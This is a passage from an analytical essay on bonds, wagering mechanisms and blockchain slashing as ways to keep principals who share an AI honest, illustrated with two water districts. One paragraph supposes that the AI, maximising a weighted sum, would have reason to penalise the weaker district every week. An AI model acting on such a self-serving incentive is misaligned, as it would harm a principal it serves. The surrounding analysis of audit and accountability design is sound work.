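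Suppose A stakes 10 and B stakes 90 in the coin-flip week. If A claims 0.99 and B claims 0.50, A wins 2.25 from B when inflow is high and pays B 6.57 when inflow is low, for an average loss of 2.16. If both claim 0.50, no money changes hands.

Chen, Liu and Wang (2018) note in *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms* that participants in this mechanism lose only a very small fraction of their stakes, even in the worst case. A's loss depends on how far apart the scores are. A risks about two-thirds of its stake by bluffing 0.99, but only a tenth by claiming 0.60 against B's 0.50. A stake can therefore be much larger than the penalty it supports.

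This matters when A wants to change the release. In the earlier example, A had to claim a little under 0.10 to make the AI hold the water, and it expected to gain 5. With B's stake at 90, A would have to stake about 48 before its expected loss on the wager outweighed that gain, although a flat bond of 10 would be enough. Wagers can discourage large lies, but they do little to prevent small ones that tip a close decision. If A's true belief is 0.12, it needs to move its claim by only 0.02. It would lose less than 0.04 on average from the wager, however much it stakes, and it expects to gain 8.8 from the held water.

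Chen and colleagues put each participant's whole stake at risk by replacing payments with lottery tickets. Each participant receives tickets in proportion to what the ordinary mechanism would have returned to it, and one ticket wins the entire pot. Expected payments stay the same, so a risk-neutral participant has the same reason to be honest. The lottery would suit a water district poorly. If both districts claimed 0.50, A would have a 90% chance of losing its stake of 10 and a 10% chance of taking the whole pot of 100.

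Their second design is more useful to the districts because it can settle wagers on unreliable measurements. Suppose the inflow gauge is wrong one week in ten. A district that believes high inflow has probability 0.90 should expect the gauge to show it with probability 0.82, so an ordinary proper score would reward the district for claiming 0.82. The remedy is to adjust the score so that, on average, it equals the score against the true outcome. With this gauge, the adjusted score is 1.125 times the score against the reading minus 0.125 times the score against the opposite reading. The districts need to know the gauge's error rate to make this adjustment.

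Honesty in the weighted-score mechanism also depends on participants not changing their beliefs when they see others' reports. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026) point out in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* that honesty may stop being optimal when participants learn from one another, though the distortion shrinks as the number of participants grows. Two districts that watch the same river and read each other's forecasts are an unfavourable case.

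The mechanism does protect against false identities, because a participant cannot raise its expected payment by splitting one stake among several accounts. A floor for each account would undo that protection, because a district that registered as two principals would get two floors.

### From wagers to weights

Freeman and colleagues turned this mechanism into their update by treating weight as the currency. Each principal wagers part of its current weight, and the payout becomes part of its next weight. Since the weights add to 1, a principal that wagered everything would get back

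weight × (1 − own loss + weighted average loss)

One bad forecast could then remove most of a principal's weight, and recovery could take a long time. Freeman and colleagues therefore let each principal wager only a fraction η of its weight and keep the rest. Adding the two parts gives the update described earlier.

In *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning*, Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta (2024) consider programs that compute the next weights from the current weights, the reports and the outcome. They observe that such a program can make honesty optimal only if its update is a truthful wagering mechanism, in which payments are never negative and always add up to the total staked. A weight update that makes honesty optimal is therefore already a kind of bond, with influence as the deposit.

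A floor removes that deposit. If the districts let A wager only the weight it holds above 0.10, then at the floor A has nothing to stake, so it cannot win anything and can never rise. If A could instead rise without being able to fall, it would gain by bluffing. For A to keep its floor and still be able to rise by being truthful, it must post something other than its guaranteed weight as a deposit.

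#### What truthfulness costs in accuracy

Freeman and colleagues prove that their update does nearly as well as the best single forecaster over a long run. Suppose there are K forecasters with equal starting weights. After T rounds, the best forecaster's weight is 1/K multiplied by one factor of (1 − η × relative loss) for each round, where relative loss is its own loss minus the weighted average. This product cannot exceed 1. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − x) is at least −x − x² when x is at most 1/2, gives

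regret ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT

Regret here is the program's expected total loss minus that of the best forecaster. Setting η to √(ln K / T) makes the two terms equal and gives a bound of 2√(T ln K). This bound has the same order as the best possible one for general losses when forecasters are honest, although a standard update can do better with quadratic loss.

For two districts over 52 weeks, η is about 0.12 and the bound is 12, out of a possible total loss of 52. Over ten years, the bound is 38 out of 520. These figures assume no floor and equal starting weights, so they are only approximate for a reservoir where A starts with a weight of 0.10.

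A small step size η also makes each week's wager small. Starting from a weight of 0.10, A can lose at most about 0.010 in a week when η is 0.12, compared with 0.045 when η is 0.5. If A wants only weight, this does not affect its honesty, because its possible gains shrink in the same proportion. But if A wants to change this week's release, the penalty shrinks while the value of the water stays the same. The districts would then need a separate charge to counter that motive.

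Requiring truthfulness appears to weaken the program's regret guarantee more when it can consult only one forecaster per round. Mortazavi and colleagues give the example of an agency that pays one forecaster, say $1,000, to research each event and never hears from the others. Freeman and colleagues built a version for this case with a regret bound proportional to T^(2/3), whereas the best programs for honest forecasters have a bound proportional to √T. With two forecasters, the truthful version's bound is about 78 after a year, more than the total possible loss, and it becomes informative only after about 177 weeks.

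Mortazavi and colleagues show that a better proof could not substantially improve the guarantee for this program. In their example, the first of two forecasters is always wrong for the opening 1% of rounds and always right afterwards. The program learns to avoid the first forecaster, so it rarely receives that forecaster's reports and its estimates of the forecaster's losses are erratic. To limit this problem, it must sometimes choose a forecaster at random, with probability γ, which also reduces accuracy. In the main case they analyse, regret is at least a constant times the sum of 1/η, ηTK/γ and γT. The product of these three terms is KT² whatever η and γ are, so they cannot all be smaller than order T^(2/3). Another truthful program might still do better.

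The districts can avoid the problem if both submit a claim every week. The problem would return if the AI had to buy forecasts and could afford only one.

The districts may also not need exact truthfulness. Sadeghi and Fazel (2023), in *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts*, describe an earlier result for forecasters who care about being chosen in every later round. Under the standard exponential update, a forecaster's best report lies within an amount proportional to 1/√T of its belief, so a longer horizon leaves less room for exaggeration. Regret still has order √(T ln K). A truncating floor removes this benefit. In the coin-flip week, a district at the floor that cares about next week's weight does best by claiming certainty, however small the step size.

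### Language models that stake on their forecasts

Luo and colleagues tested wagers on the predictions of language models. In the weighted-score mechanism, a rational participant stakes nothing if it expects to score below the average and as much as possible if it expects to score above it. Such all-or-nothing stakes are too crude to serve as weights, so they changed the payment to

stake × (own score − a baseline set by the others − c × stake)

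The last term makes large stakes increasingly expensive. A participant's best stake is its expected advantage over the baseline, divided by 2c, or zero if it expects no advantage. Honesty remains optimal even if participants learn from one another, because a participant's own report cannot affect the baseline.

The payments no longer add to zero, so someone must cover a possible deficit. With the experiment's settings, the deficit could reach 0.5 per question, on a scoring scale from 0 to 1. Raising c lowers this maximum but also discourages staking.

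Luo and colleagues tried two baselines. One is the average of the others' scores, which can give a participant with no special knowledge a guaranteed profit. If two districts with equal stakes claim 0.20 and 0.80, a third can claim 0.50 and score 0.75 whatever happens, against an average of 0.66 for the others. The other baseline is the score of the others' average claim. This prevents the guaranteed profit, but a participant's expected payment can rise when a rival's forecast improves.

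The experiment used four models with seven to nine billion parameters each: Gemma-2, Llama 3.1 and two medical models, Aloe and BioMistral. Luo and colleagues froze the models and trained a small network for each one to set the model's stake based on its internal state. The combined forecast was the stake-weighted average of the models' forecasts. They compared this method with seven others, including equal weights, weights based on each model's certainty, and stacking, in which a central network reads the internal states of all the models. The table shows the percentage of questions each method answered correctly, with the average-score baseline used for the wagers.

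| Questions and models | Equal weights | Own certainty | Wagers | Central stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA, four copies of Aloe, one with a relevant abstract | 71.7 | 79.2 | 87.0 | 87.8 |
| MedMCQA, four different models | 76.5 | 74.4 | 81.2 | 82.7 |
| MMLU, four different models | 85.2 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 87.1 |
| ARC-Challenge, four different models | 87.4 | 89.2 | 89.9 | 90.4 |
| PubMedQA, four different models, one with a relevant abstract and one with an irrelevant one | 74.6 | 71.4 | 81.2 | 84.4 |

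Wagers performed almost as well as central stacking without giving any central program access to the models' private information. They helped most when one model had information the others lacked. They added little when one model was already the strongest, as on MMLU, where Gemma-2 alone answered 87.2% correctly, slightly more than the combined forecast.

In a synthetic forecasting test, one copy of Gemma-2 received evidence that often made the correct forecast less certain. Weighting the copies by certainty therefore favoured the uninformed ones. With four copies, the combined forecast was 44 points from the correct probabilities on a 100-point scale, compared with 33 under equal weights and 9 under wagers. With twelve copies, the error rose to 24 points under wagers but stayed at 8 under central stacking. An AI that gives more say to confident principals would similarly favour a reckless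 claim, and wagers reduce this error.

Overconfidence also cost the model money. On MedMCQA, Gemma-2 was poorly calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities did not match how often it was right, and it lost money on average. Correcting its probabilities cut its average loss by about half. A participant could avoid any loss by staking nothing, yet all four uncorrected models lost money on average on MMLU, although the margin of error included zero for two of them.

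The experiment did not test whether stakes prevent lying. The models' forecasts were fixed, so none of them could exaggerate to gain influence, and none had an interest in a decision that depended on the forecast. The mechanism also has no floor on influence. A model with no expected advantage stakes nothing and loses its influence because it drops out of the average. District A would keep its weight of 0.10 even if it staked nothing, so it could keep making reckless claims without risking a deposit. The bond would have to be compulsory for a principal with a floor.

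## Slashing: which false claims can be proved and punished

A compulsory bond needs a rule for when a district loses it. The graded charges take a little after every bad forecast, regardless of fault. Slashing can take most of a deposit at once, but only after someone proves a fault. Proof-of-stake blockchains use slashing, and their record helps to show which faults can be proved.

### How a blockchain proves a fault

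A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers keep in agreement. In a proof-of-stake blockchain, the operators of these computers, called validators, deposit tokens as a stake and sign votes on which batch of transactions, or block, comes next. The main offence is signing two conflicting blocks. If enough validators do this, two versions of the record can both look final, and someone can spend the same tokens once in each. An exchange that trusted the wrong version may already have paid out cash.

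Double-signing can be proved from the signed messages themselves. Each validator signs with its own secret key, so anyone who holds both messages can show that the same key signed them. Software checks the signatures, and the protocol then removes some or all of the validator's stake. *STAKESURE* (Deb, Raynor and Kannan, 2024) calls this kind of fault algorithmically attributable, because a program can detect it and identify the offender without human judgement. Other faults, such as censoring transactions or halting the chain, are only socially attributable. A missing vote may come from a hostile validator or a slow network, and people have to argue about which it was. The paper therefore limits its analysis of slashing mainly to double-signing.

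They also explain why the penalty must fall on the offender alone. The risk that an attack might make the token worthless does not deter validators, even though they all hold it. Suppose a validator has a stake of 100 and expects a reward of 5 for honest work. A briber offers 6 if the attack fails and a trivial sum if it succeeds. If the attack fails, the bribed validator has 106 instead of 105. If it succeeds, the stake is worthless whether or not this validator took part, so even the trivial sum is an improvement. Every validator does better by accepting, and a successful attack costs the briber almost nothing. With slashing, only validators who take part lose their 100 in the version of the record that survives. An attack needs about a third of all stake, so it now costs about that much. Deb and colleagues report that Ethereum validators had staked $33 billion in June 2023, which would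 put the cost at $11 billion.

The districts face the same problem. A's false claims may make the whole arrangement less valuable, but A keeps the gain from them while B bears much of the loss.

Deb and colleagues argue that an attacker could not take all of the roughly $410 billion in assets that Ethereum held at the time, so comparing that figure with the $11 billion is misleading. Honest validators reject invalid transfers, so an attacker profits mainly from transactions that have consequences outside the blockchain and are completed before anyone notices the conflict. Similarly, A's deposit has to cover what A can gain from a false claim before the gauge exposes it, which is much less than the value of the reservoir.

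### Keeping the deposit within reach

Slashing cannot punish an offender who has already withdrawn the stake. Deb and colleagues note that validators who have left the system could sign a rival version of its old history at no cost. Blockchains such as Ethereum limit the damage by having users ignore rival versions that branch off more than a set number of weeks or months in the past. Slashing can punish more recent faults only if the stake stays locked long enough for them to be discovered.

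A claim about weekly inflow can be checked after a week, but correcting the gauge reading or auditing A's data may take longer. If A makes one claim a week, each with a deposit of 10, and review takes eight weeks, A always has 80 locked up. A claim about the summer snowmelt would tie up its deposit for months.

Locking up a deposit is also useless if the offenders control the penalty. *Too Late to Slash* (Chung and Liu-Zhang, 2026) points out that a slashing penalty takes effect only when validators enter it in the record, and that a large enough group of offenders can keep it out until they have withdrawn their stakes. The paper concludes that the amount at stake does not by itself measure a blockchain's security. Its model is idealised and ignores any fall in the token's price, and escaping the penalty takes a larger group than the attack alone would. But the general point applies to any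 deposit. Ordinary collateral works because the bank can seize it without the borrower's agreement.

District A in the reservoir example has too little weight to block a penalty, so the danger is that the AI will penalise it too readily. Suppose the AI decided on forfeits as it decides on releases, by maximising the weighted sum, and paid them to B. If both districts value money equally, each unit moved from A to B would subtract 0.10 from the sum and add 0.90. The AI would then have a reason to find A at fault every week, so an outside body should hold the deposits and apply the rule.

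Where the forfeited stake goes also affects behaviour. Most systems destroy slashed tokens, which punishes the offender but does not compensate the victims. Deb and colleagues propose that users buy insurance in advance and collect from the slashed stake. Their scheme still destroys part of the stake, so that an attacker who is also insured cannot attack for free. They argue that this insurance creates no moral hazard because it pays only for harm that users can prove. That restriction would leave B uninsured against most reckless claims.

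### Withholding rewards instead

A blockchain can also punish misbehaving validators through dilution, which lets them keep their tokens but gives them none of the newly issued ones. *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias, 2024) compares dilution with slashing. Cardano uses dilution to discourage validators from abstaining, and Cosmos combines it with slashing. Dilution avoids the technical and legal trouble of locking up assets, but the new tokens reduce the value of what ordinary users hold. In the paper's model, either penalty can make it unprofitable for a single validator to accept a bribe when the others are honest, but there is still an equilibrium in which every validator accepts.

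Dilution, which withholds an offender's rewards, is usually a milder threat than slashing, which takes the stake itself. If a stake of 100 earns 5 a year, withholding a year's rewards costs the offender 5, while slashing can cost 100. Dilution also works only if the offender has rewards to lose. A district at its floor has no extra influence to withhold, because all the influence it has is guaranteed.

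*Adversarial Procurement in Blockchains* (Bahrani, Neuder and Weinberg, 2026) finds that deposits can also make it cheaper to get work done. In its model, a protocol needs at least one of several untrusted suppliers to deliver a computation. The recommended design balances the waste of asking all of them against the risk of asking only one. It picks one supplier at random as the leader and asks each of several backups with some probability. If the protocol can only pay rewards, its worst-case cost grows with the logarithm of the harm from non-delivery, multiplied by the ratio of all suppliers to honest ones. Letting the protocol take deposits can greatly reduce this cost.

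The districts could use a deposit in the same way to make sure that claims arrive on time. Everyone can see whether A met the weekly deadline. But A would lose its deposit whatever the reason it was late, even if a flood had cut its communications.

### Why a miss is weak evidence

An honest validator can avoid signing two conflicting blocks by taking care, but even a careful forecaster sometimes misses. A miss is still some evidence of recklessness. Suppose that one in five of A's 0.90 claims is a bluff about something with only a 50% chance of being true, and the rest are sound. Out of 100 claims, the 80 sound ones produce about 8 misses and the 20 bluffs produce about 10. A miss therefore raises the chance that A was bluffing from 20% to 56%. If the districts slashed for every miss, nearly half of the forfeits would fall on sound claims, and the 10 bluffs that came true would go unpunished.

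The rule could instead use a longer record, and take A's deposit if at least 5 out of 20 claims of 0.90 fail.

| True chance behind each 0.90 claim | Chance of losing the deposit |
|---|---|
| 0.90 (sound) | 4% |
| 0.75 | 59% |
| 0.50 | 99% |

This catches a district that bluffs on every coin flip, but it often misses milder exaggeration. It also eventually punishes honest districts, since a sound forecaster has a 36% chance of losing the deposit at least once over ten such sets of claims. A can also keep count of its misses. If it has only one after 17 claims, it can bluff on the last three without risking the deposit, because three more misses would bring the total to only 4.

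Some designs treat statistical evidence as proof. In *BE-CTDE* (2026), AI agents that learn together each post a stake, which they forfeit if an anomaly detector flags their behaviour. If the stake is 25 and an agent gains 10 by misbehaving without being flagged, misbehaviour loses money on average once the chance of a flag exceeds 29%. This approach is a problem for forecasts, because an unusual claim may be the most useful one. If A's gauges have detected something that B's have not, A's claim will look like an anomaly.

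Whether the districts miss together also matters. In a blockchain, one validator's double signature may well be an accident, but simultaneous double signatures from a third of the stake look like an attack, so a designer might raise the penalty with the number of offenders. For forecasts, a shared error is instead a reason to lower the penalty. If both districts claim 0.90 and the week turns out dry, they probably relied on the same faulty gauge or met weather nobody foresaw. The graded charge based on A's unprotected weight already allows for this, because equal errors leave the weights unchanged and A forfeits nothing. Unfortunately, two districts that grew careless together would also forfeit nothing.

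### Punishing outcomes or punishing carelessness

Under strict liability, people pay for the harm they cause however careful they were, while under a negligence rule they pay only if they took less care than a set standard requires.

Slashing for double-signing is a form of strict liability, since the software can prove that a validator double-signed but not why. Chung and Liu-Zhang note that operational errors, such as running two copies of the validator software with the same key, are a common cause of slashing. Validators can accept strict liability because a careful operator can avoid these errors.

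The graded charges on forecasts are also strict, but they are small when the error is small. They work more like a price than a punishment, and they give A a reason to make any improvement to its forecasts that saves more than it costs. If a new snow sensor costs 1 a week and lowers A's average charge by 1.5, A will buy it. A negligence rule would not charge A for honest errors, but A would then buy the sensor only if the standard of care required it.

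A strict rule needs only the claim and an agreed reading of the outcome. A negligence rule also needs a written standard and a trustworthy record of what A did before making the claim.

| Possible fault | Evidence needed | Could an honest district lose its deposit? |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the AI and someone else conflicting forecasts at the same time | Both signed forecasts | Only through a clerical mistake |
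| Submitting a claim late | A time-stamped record | Yes, if communications fail |
| Altering gauge data afterwards | A copy or code recorded at the time | Only if the record is faulty |
| Skipping an agreed forecasting procedure | A log of each step | Yes, if the log is incomplete |
| Missing once on a 0.90 claim | The gauge reading | Yes, one time in ten |
| Claiming 0.01 while believing 0.50 | A's private belief | The rule cannot observe this fault |

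Conflicting forecasts are the closest equivalent to double-signing. Suppose A tells the AI that the chance of high inflow is 0.01, so that the AI holds the water, but sends its own canal managers a signed forecast of 0.50 on the same morning. The two forecasts show that at least one number was insincere or careless, whatever the inflow turns out to be that week. But once A knows that conflicting forecasts are punished, it can make its internal forecasts match its claims or stop writing them down.

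#### Checking the procedure behind a claim

Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, built a system that could serve as a model for a carelessness rule. A company that supplies an AI agent registers promises about the agent's behaviour and puts money in escrow. The promises must be objective enough for software to check, such as "never send money to this account" rather than "never send money to people I don't like". The system logs the agent's actions, and a user who finds a broken promise can file a challenge. If a verifier checks the log and confirms the violation, the escrow pays the user.

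After every entry, the system also signs a short code computed from the whole log and sends it to the user, so later changes to those entries can be detected. A supplier that does not produce a matching log within three days loses the case. The districts could adopt the same rule, which would stop A from avoiding a penalty by losing its records.

Hua and colleagues tested the system on three sets of tasks for AI agents. The system found at least one violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained any, with a false-positive rate of 6.7%. When the agents recorded users' permissions and security-relevant actions as structured data instead of leaving them in ordinary conversation, the detection rate rose to 79.8% and the false-positive rate to 7.4%.

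Suppose the districts require A to run an agreed model on each week's readings, log the result, and keep its claim within 0.10 of that result. If the check is as accurate as the improved system and A is careless one week in 20, then over 1,000 weeks the check would catch about 40 of the 50 careless weeks and wrongly flag about 70 of the 950 careful ones. Almost two-thirds of the flags would be mistaken, so a person should review each flag before A loses a large deposit. A short list of forecasting steps may be easier to log than an AI agent's work, but nobody has measured that.

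Widening the permitted gap between the model and the claim reduces false accusations but lets more false claims go unpunished. *TAO* (2025) deals with a similar trade-off in checking whether operators ran a neural network correctly. Rounding can make honest runs on different machines give slightly different results, so the check has to tolerate small differences, and some fraud can go undetected as a result. The penalty calculations account for the rates of missed fraud and false accusation. The design relies on random audits and on challenges from outsiders, and both operators and challengers post deposits. If audits cover 20% of results, challenges cover another 10%, and the check rarely misses fraud, the chance of catching a cheat is about 30%.

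A tolerance of 0.10 would stop A from turning a model result of 0.50 into a claim of 0.01, but not from turning 0.12 into 0.09, which was enough in the earlier example to make the AI hold the water. The districts could remove the tolerance, but then A's claim would only repeat the model's result, and the AI would lose anything A's staff know that isn't in the model.

### When nobody can agree on the outcome

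The districts can settle most inflow claims by reading a gauge. But A might claim that farmers will cope with a smaller allocation, or that a new levee has made flooding less harmful. No instrument can quickly settle these claims, so someone has to judge them.

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) matches the type of check to the task. The system accepts exact work, such as sorting a list, only if a mathematical proof shows that it is correct. For tasks such as classification, several programs do the same work, and the system accepts the result if enough of them agree. People review subjective work, such as strategic advice.

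Ruan and Zhang calculate stakes from assumed detection rates, not measured ones. They give each honest program in the second type of check a 50% chance of detecting a fault. Three honest programs then catch 87.5% of faults, because all three miss a fault only 12.5% of the time. If one of the three colludes with the offender, the rate falls to 75%. If two collude, they outvote the third, and the rate falls to zero. Assuming a 12% chance that any given program colludes, the overall rate is about 80%. It would be 63% if each honest program's chance of detecting a fault were 33%, and about 90% if that chance were 67%.

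The required stake depends heavily on such numbers. Under Ruan and Zhang's rule, a participant loses only 33% of a stake after a proven fault, so at the 80% rate a task worth $100,000 needs a stake of about $376,000. At an annual return of 5%, locking up that sum costs an honest participant about $52 a day. The stakes in their prototype are much smaller and would deter only frauds worth less than about ten cents. They also note that no stake is large enough if the chance of detection is zero. This applies to a private belief that leaves no trace.

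Agreement between checkers is also less informative when they share a source of error. Ruan and Zhang warn that detection would get worse if the checking programs all relied on the same compromised AI model. Two districts that read the same gauge have a similar weakness, and if they disagree, there is no majority to indicate which one is wrong.

#### Panels that punish dissent

*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses a voting panel to audit the reasoning of AI systems. Software checks the simplest steps, language models check harder ones, and human experts judge the most ambiguous. A step passes if auditors holding about two-thirds of the panel's stake approve it. If a human expert's vote disagrees with the consensus, the rule counts it as incorrect and slashes the expert with a probability between 0.2 and 0.5. The probability is higher for experts who have agreed with the consensus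 less often.

In Huang and colleagues' example, an expert earns 6 for agreeing with the consensus, loses 8 if slashed, and otherwise gets nothing. They assume that honest experts err 30% of the time. Even at the highest slashing rate, 50%, an honest expert expects 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 8 = 3.0 per vote. The calculation treats disagreement with the consensus as error, which is reasonable only if the consensus is usually right.

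An expert who expects to be in the minority has a reason to vote insincerely. Suppose an expert with a perfect record believes that a step should pass but sees a 70% chance that the panel will fail it. A vote to pass has an expected value of 0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 0.2 × 8 = 0.68, compared with 3.72 for a vote to fail. *TRUST* hides the votes until everyone has committed, so experts cannot copy each other, but they can still guess how the others will vote.

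The payments can also favour carelessness. If the panel approves nine steps out of ten, an expert who approves everything without reading it agrees with the consensus 90% of the time. Once the expert's record reflects this, they earn about 5.2 per vote, while an honest expert who studies every step and errs 30% of the time earns about 3.5.

A panel is vulnerable to the kind of bribery that Deb and colleagues describe. A briber can promise to compensate any panellist who votes for the false answer and ends up in the minority. If everyone accepts, nobody is in the minority and the briber pays nothing. Slashing helps against this on a blockchain when the honest version of the record survives and includes the penalty. But a panel slashes whoever votes against the majority, so slashing deters votes against whichever answer the panellists expect to win.

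In the reservoir example, a panel that weighted votes by influence would let B decide every dispute, because B's influence of 0.90 exceeds the two-thirds threshold. An independent reviewer with a fixed fee would have less reason to follow the majority. If even a reviewer could not establish the facts, the districts should not slash.

### Deposits for AI agents

Most proposals for deposits in AI systems require them from the agents or from the people who run or check the agents. The deposits come from the learning agents in *BE-CTDE*, operators and challengers in *TAO*, auditors in *TRUST*, and the company that supplies the agent in the proposal by Hua and colleagues. These deposits protect people from bad conduct or bad checking by the system, but when people share an AI and have guaranteed influence over it, the danger is that one of them misleads it.

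Ruan and Zhang come closer to bonding a principal, because every agent in their design has a human owner who bears the agent's penalties. This works when each agent acts for one owner. If the districts own the AI jointly, both would bear the penalty for a bad release, even if only A's claim had caused it.

Hua and colleagues' system also requires a small bond from any user who challenges the supplier, and the supplier keeps it if the verifier finds no violation. The user therefore stakes money on a factual statement, as A would on a claim. But the log is usually enough to settle whether a promise was broken, while there is no comparable record of whether A believed its forecast.

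Bonding only the supplier could even make A more reckless. Suppose the supplier promises that the reservoir will never rise above a certain level. A falsely claims that inflow will almost certainly be low, so the AI holds the water, and the reservoir rises above that level. The supplier pays B for the damage, so B has less reason to investigate A. The supplier could exclude losses caused by a false claim, but it would then have to prove that the claim was false when A made it.

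*BE-CTDE* also permanently bars an agent from influencing training once its stake falls below a minimum. The districts cannot do this to A without abolishing its floor.

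## Principals who cannot afford a bond

A deposit deters a reckless claim only if the principal has enough to lose. In the earlier example, deterring District A from a false claim took a bond of 10, because the claim gained A an expected 5 and failed half the time. If A has only 4 that anyone can take, it expects to lose 2 on each lie and still comes out 3 ahead. This is true whether the districts' agreement sets the forfeit at 10, 25 or 2,000.

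### A penalty cannot exceed what the principal owns

A party is judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full what a court finds it owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) shows that such a party treats any liability above its assets as if it were equal to its assets. A $100,000 liability deters someone with $30,000 no more than a $30,000 liability would. Such people take part in risky activities too often, and take too little care when they do.

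How much care these principals take depends on the liability rule. Suppose a thorough analysis of the gauge readings costs A 2 in staff time and cuts the chance of a serious forecasting error from 30% to 10%. Each error costs B 20, so the analysis saves B 4 on average and is worth doing. Under either a strict rule or a carelessness rule, A pays no more than its assets. Under the carelessness rule, it pays nothing if it did the analysis. The table shows how much A expects to save by doing the analysis.

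| A's assets | Saving under a strict rule | Saving under a carelessness rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 12 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 6.0 |

A does the analysis if it saves A more than 2, which requires assets above 10 under the strict rule but only about 6.7 under the carelessness rule. Shavell proves the general result that the threshold is lower under a carelessness rule, because care removes all liability under that rule but only makes liability less likely under a strict one. This is a reason to prefer a carelessness rule for poor principals, although the rule requires a reliable log of A's work.

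The districts could instead demand a large bond before A makes any claim. Shavell objects that a minimum asset requirement, which admits only those who own a set amount, shuts out people who could pay for the harm they should expect to cause. He describes a chemical plant whose accidents could cost several million dollars but are so unlikely that the expected loss is about $100,000. Anyone willing to pay $100,000 should be able to run the plant, but a $2 million requirement would exclude some of them.

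*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that the best asset requirement is always below the full harm. Someone who owns almost enough to pay for the harm already has nearly the right incentives, so admitting that person does almost no damage. In one example, an activity has a 10% chance of causing harm of 100. Two-thirds of people would gain 5 from it and the rest would gain 15, so only those who gain 15 should take part. Without a requirement, people with assets below 50 would all take part, because they expect to pay less than 5. A requirement of 50 keeps out everyone who gains only 5, but it also keeps out people who gain 15 and own less than 50.

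A bond works by excluding principals who do not post it, but a guaranteed floor of influence rules that out. If A cannot post the required bond, the districts must either take away its influence or let it make claims without a bond. They can face the same choice later in the season if A posts its only 10 and loses it on a false claim. If they then let A continue without a bond, it can lie every week at no further risk, for an expected gain of 5 each time. Although a bond of 10 would be enough to deter a single lie, it would not deter A from telling the first lie if A could then keep lying without a bond.

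### Small budgets distort honest claims

A shortage of money also affects principals that only want to score well. *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules* (Fortnow and Sami, 2018) studies forecasters who take turns revising a shared forecast. Each one receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the old one, and pays if the difference is negative. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster with unlimited money who revises once does best by moving the forecast to their own belief. A forecaster with a limited budget can't make a revision that might cost more than they have.

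When there are only two outcomes, a principal with a small budget moves the forecast only part of the way to what it believes. Suppose the shared forecast for high inflow is 0.50, A believes 0.90, and the districts use the quadratic rule. If A moved the forecast to 0.90 and inflow turned out low, A would lose 0.81 − 0.25 = 0.56. If A can lose at most 0.24, its best claim is 0.70, which risks 0.49 − 0.25 = 0.24. The AI then learns that A believes 0.70 or more, but not how much more. The budget would also stop A from bluffing with 0.99.

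With three outcomes, a limited budget can make part of A's claim overshoot its belief. Suppose the districts forecast low, normal and high inflow, starting from one-third each, and A believes the chances are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. Under the three-outcome version of the quadratic rule, moving to this belief would risk 0.593. If A has only 0.354, its best claim is 0.19, 0.27 and 0.54. This moves the shared forecast for normal inflow from 0.33 to 0.27, past the 0.30 that A believes. A straight move toward its belief on the same budget would give about 0.18, 0.31 and 0.51. The budget limits A's loss if inflow is low, and within that limit A scores best by keeping normal and high inflow in the ratio it believes, which is one to two.

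Fortnow and Sami prove that every smooth scoring rule that meets a mild condition, which all common rules satisfy, produces such distortions for some beliefs and budgets. Their proof considers a claim halfway between the starting forecast and the forecaster's belief, where the budget limits the loss from one outcome, say low inflow. The forecaster can still adjust the claim so that its low-inflow score stays the same while its normal-inflow score rises and its high-inflow score falls, or the reverse. The halfway claim is best only if the rate of this trade-off matches the ratio of the forecaster's beliefs about those two outcomes. But the same claim is also halfway between a slightly different starting forecast and a slightly different belief with another ratio, and the rate cannot match both ratios.

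They also show that a range of beliefs can lead to the same claim, so later forecasters cannot work out what an earlier one believed even if they know that forecaster's budget. The impossibility also holds for joint forecasts of two independent yes-or-no events, such as high inflow and an early snowmelt.

The remedy is the Scaled Scoring Mechanism, which requires a deposit in advance. Let b be the deposit and B the largest loss any move could cause. The mechanism multiplies both the movement of the forecast and the payment by b/B, or by 1 if b is larger than B. In the two-outcome example B is 1, so if A deposits 0.24 and claims 0.90, the shared forecast moves from 0.50 to about 0.60. A's payment is a fixed fraction of a proper score, so A does best by stating its true belief. An honest claim never has a negative expected payment, so A has no reason to hold back part of its budget. A also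 cannot profit by splitting the deposit among several false identities that report one after another.

This solves the honesty problem by tying influence to wealth. A's belief now moves the forecast only to 0.60, down from 0.70, and without a deposit A could not move it at all. A would still have its weight of 0.10, but the AI would choose the best release for A using forecasts that only B could afford to change. The proof also assumes that forecasters care only about their payments, but A cares about the water too.

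### The cost of keeping money locked up

Even a principal that can raise the money for a bond can't use that money while it is on deposit. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models AI agents that sell services under identities they can abandon and get more business as their reputation improves. Each agent stakes a fixed fraction of the money customers entrust to it. Each unit of stake costs the agent an amount *a* per period, because it could have used that money elsewhere. An honest agent earns a fee *f* on each unit entrusted to it. A dishonest agent takes a share *θ* of the entrusted money, loses its stake, and in the main version of the model starts again with almost no reputation.

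A larger stake therefore raises the cost of honesty as well as the cost of cheating. A cheat loses the stake once, while an honest agent pays to hold it in every period. If β is the value today of 1 received next period, these holding costs have a present value of a/(1 − β) per unit of stake. When a is below 1 − β, a larger stake makes cheating less tempting for every agent. When a is above 1 − β, a larger stake makes cheating more tempting for any agent whose volume of business exceeds

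β × volume after a restart / (a − (1 − β))

This threshold applies in the limiting case where honest work does not change reputation and an agent that has restarted would do best by cheating again.

Greater temptation does not necessarily lead to more cheating. In the same limiting case, Gatta and colleagues prove that a larger stake never makes cheating the more profitable choice for an agent that would otherwise do better by being honest, as long as the cost of holding the stake, a, is below the fee, f. The guarantee could fail if the cost exceeded the fee, a case they leave to future work. When they solved the full model numerically, larger stakes generally narrowed the range of reputations at which cheating was more profitable than honesty.

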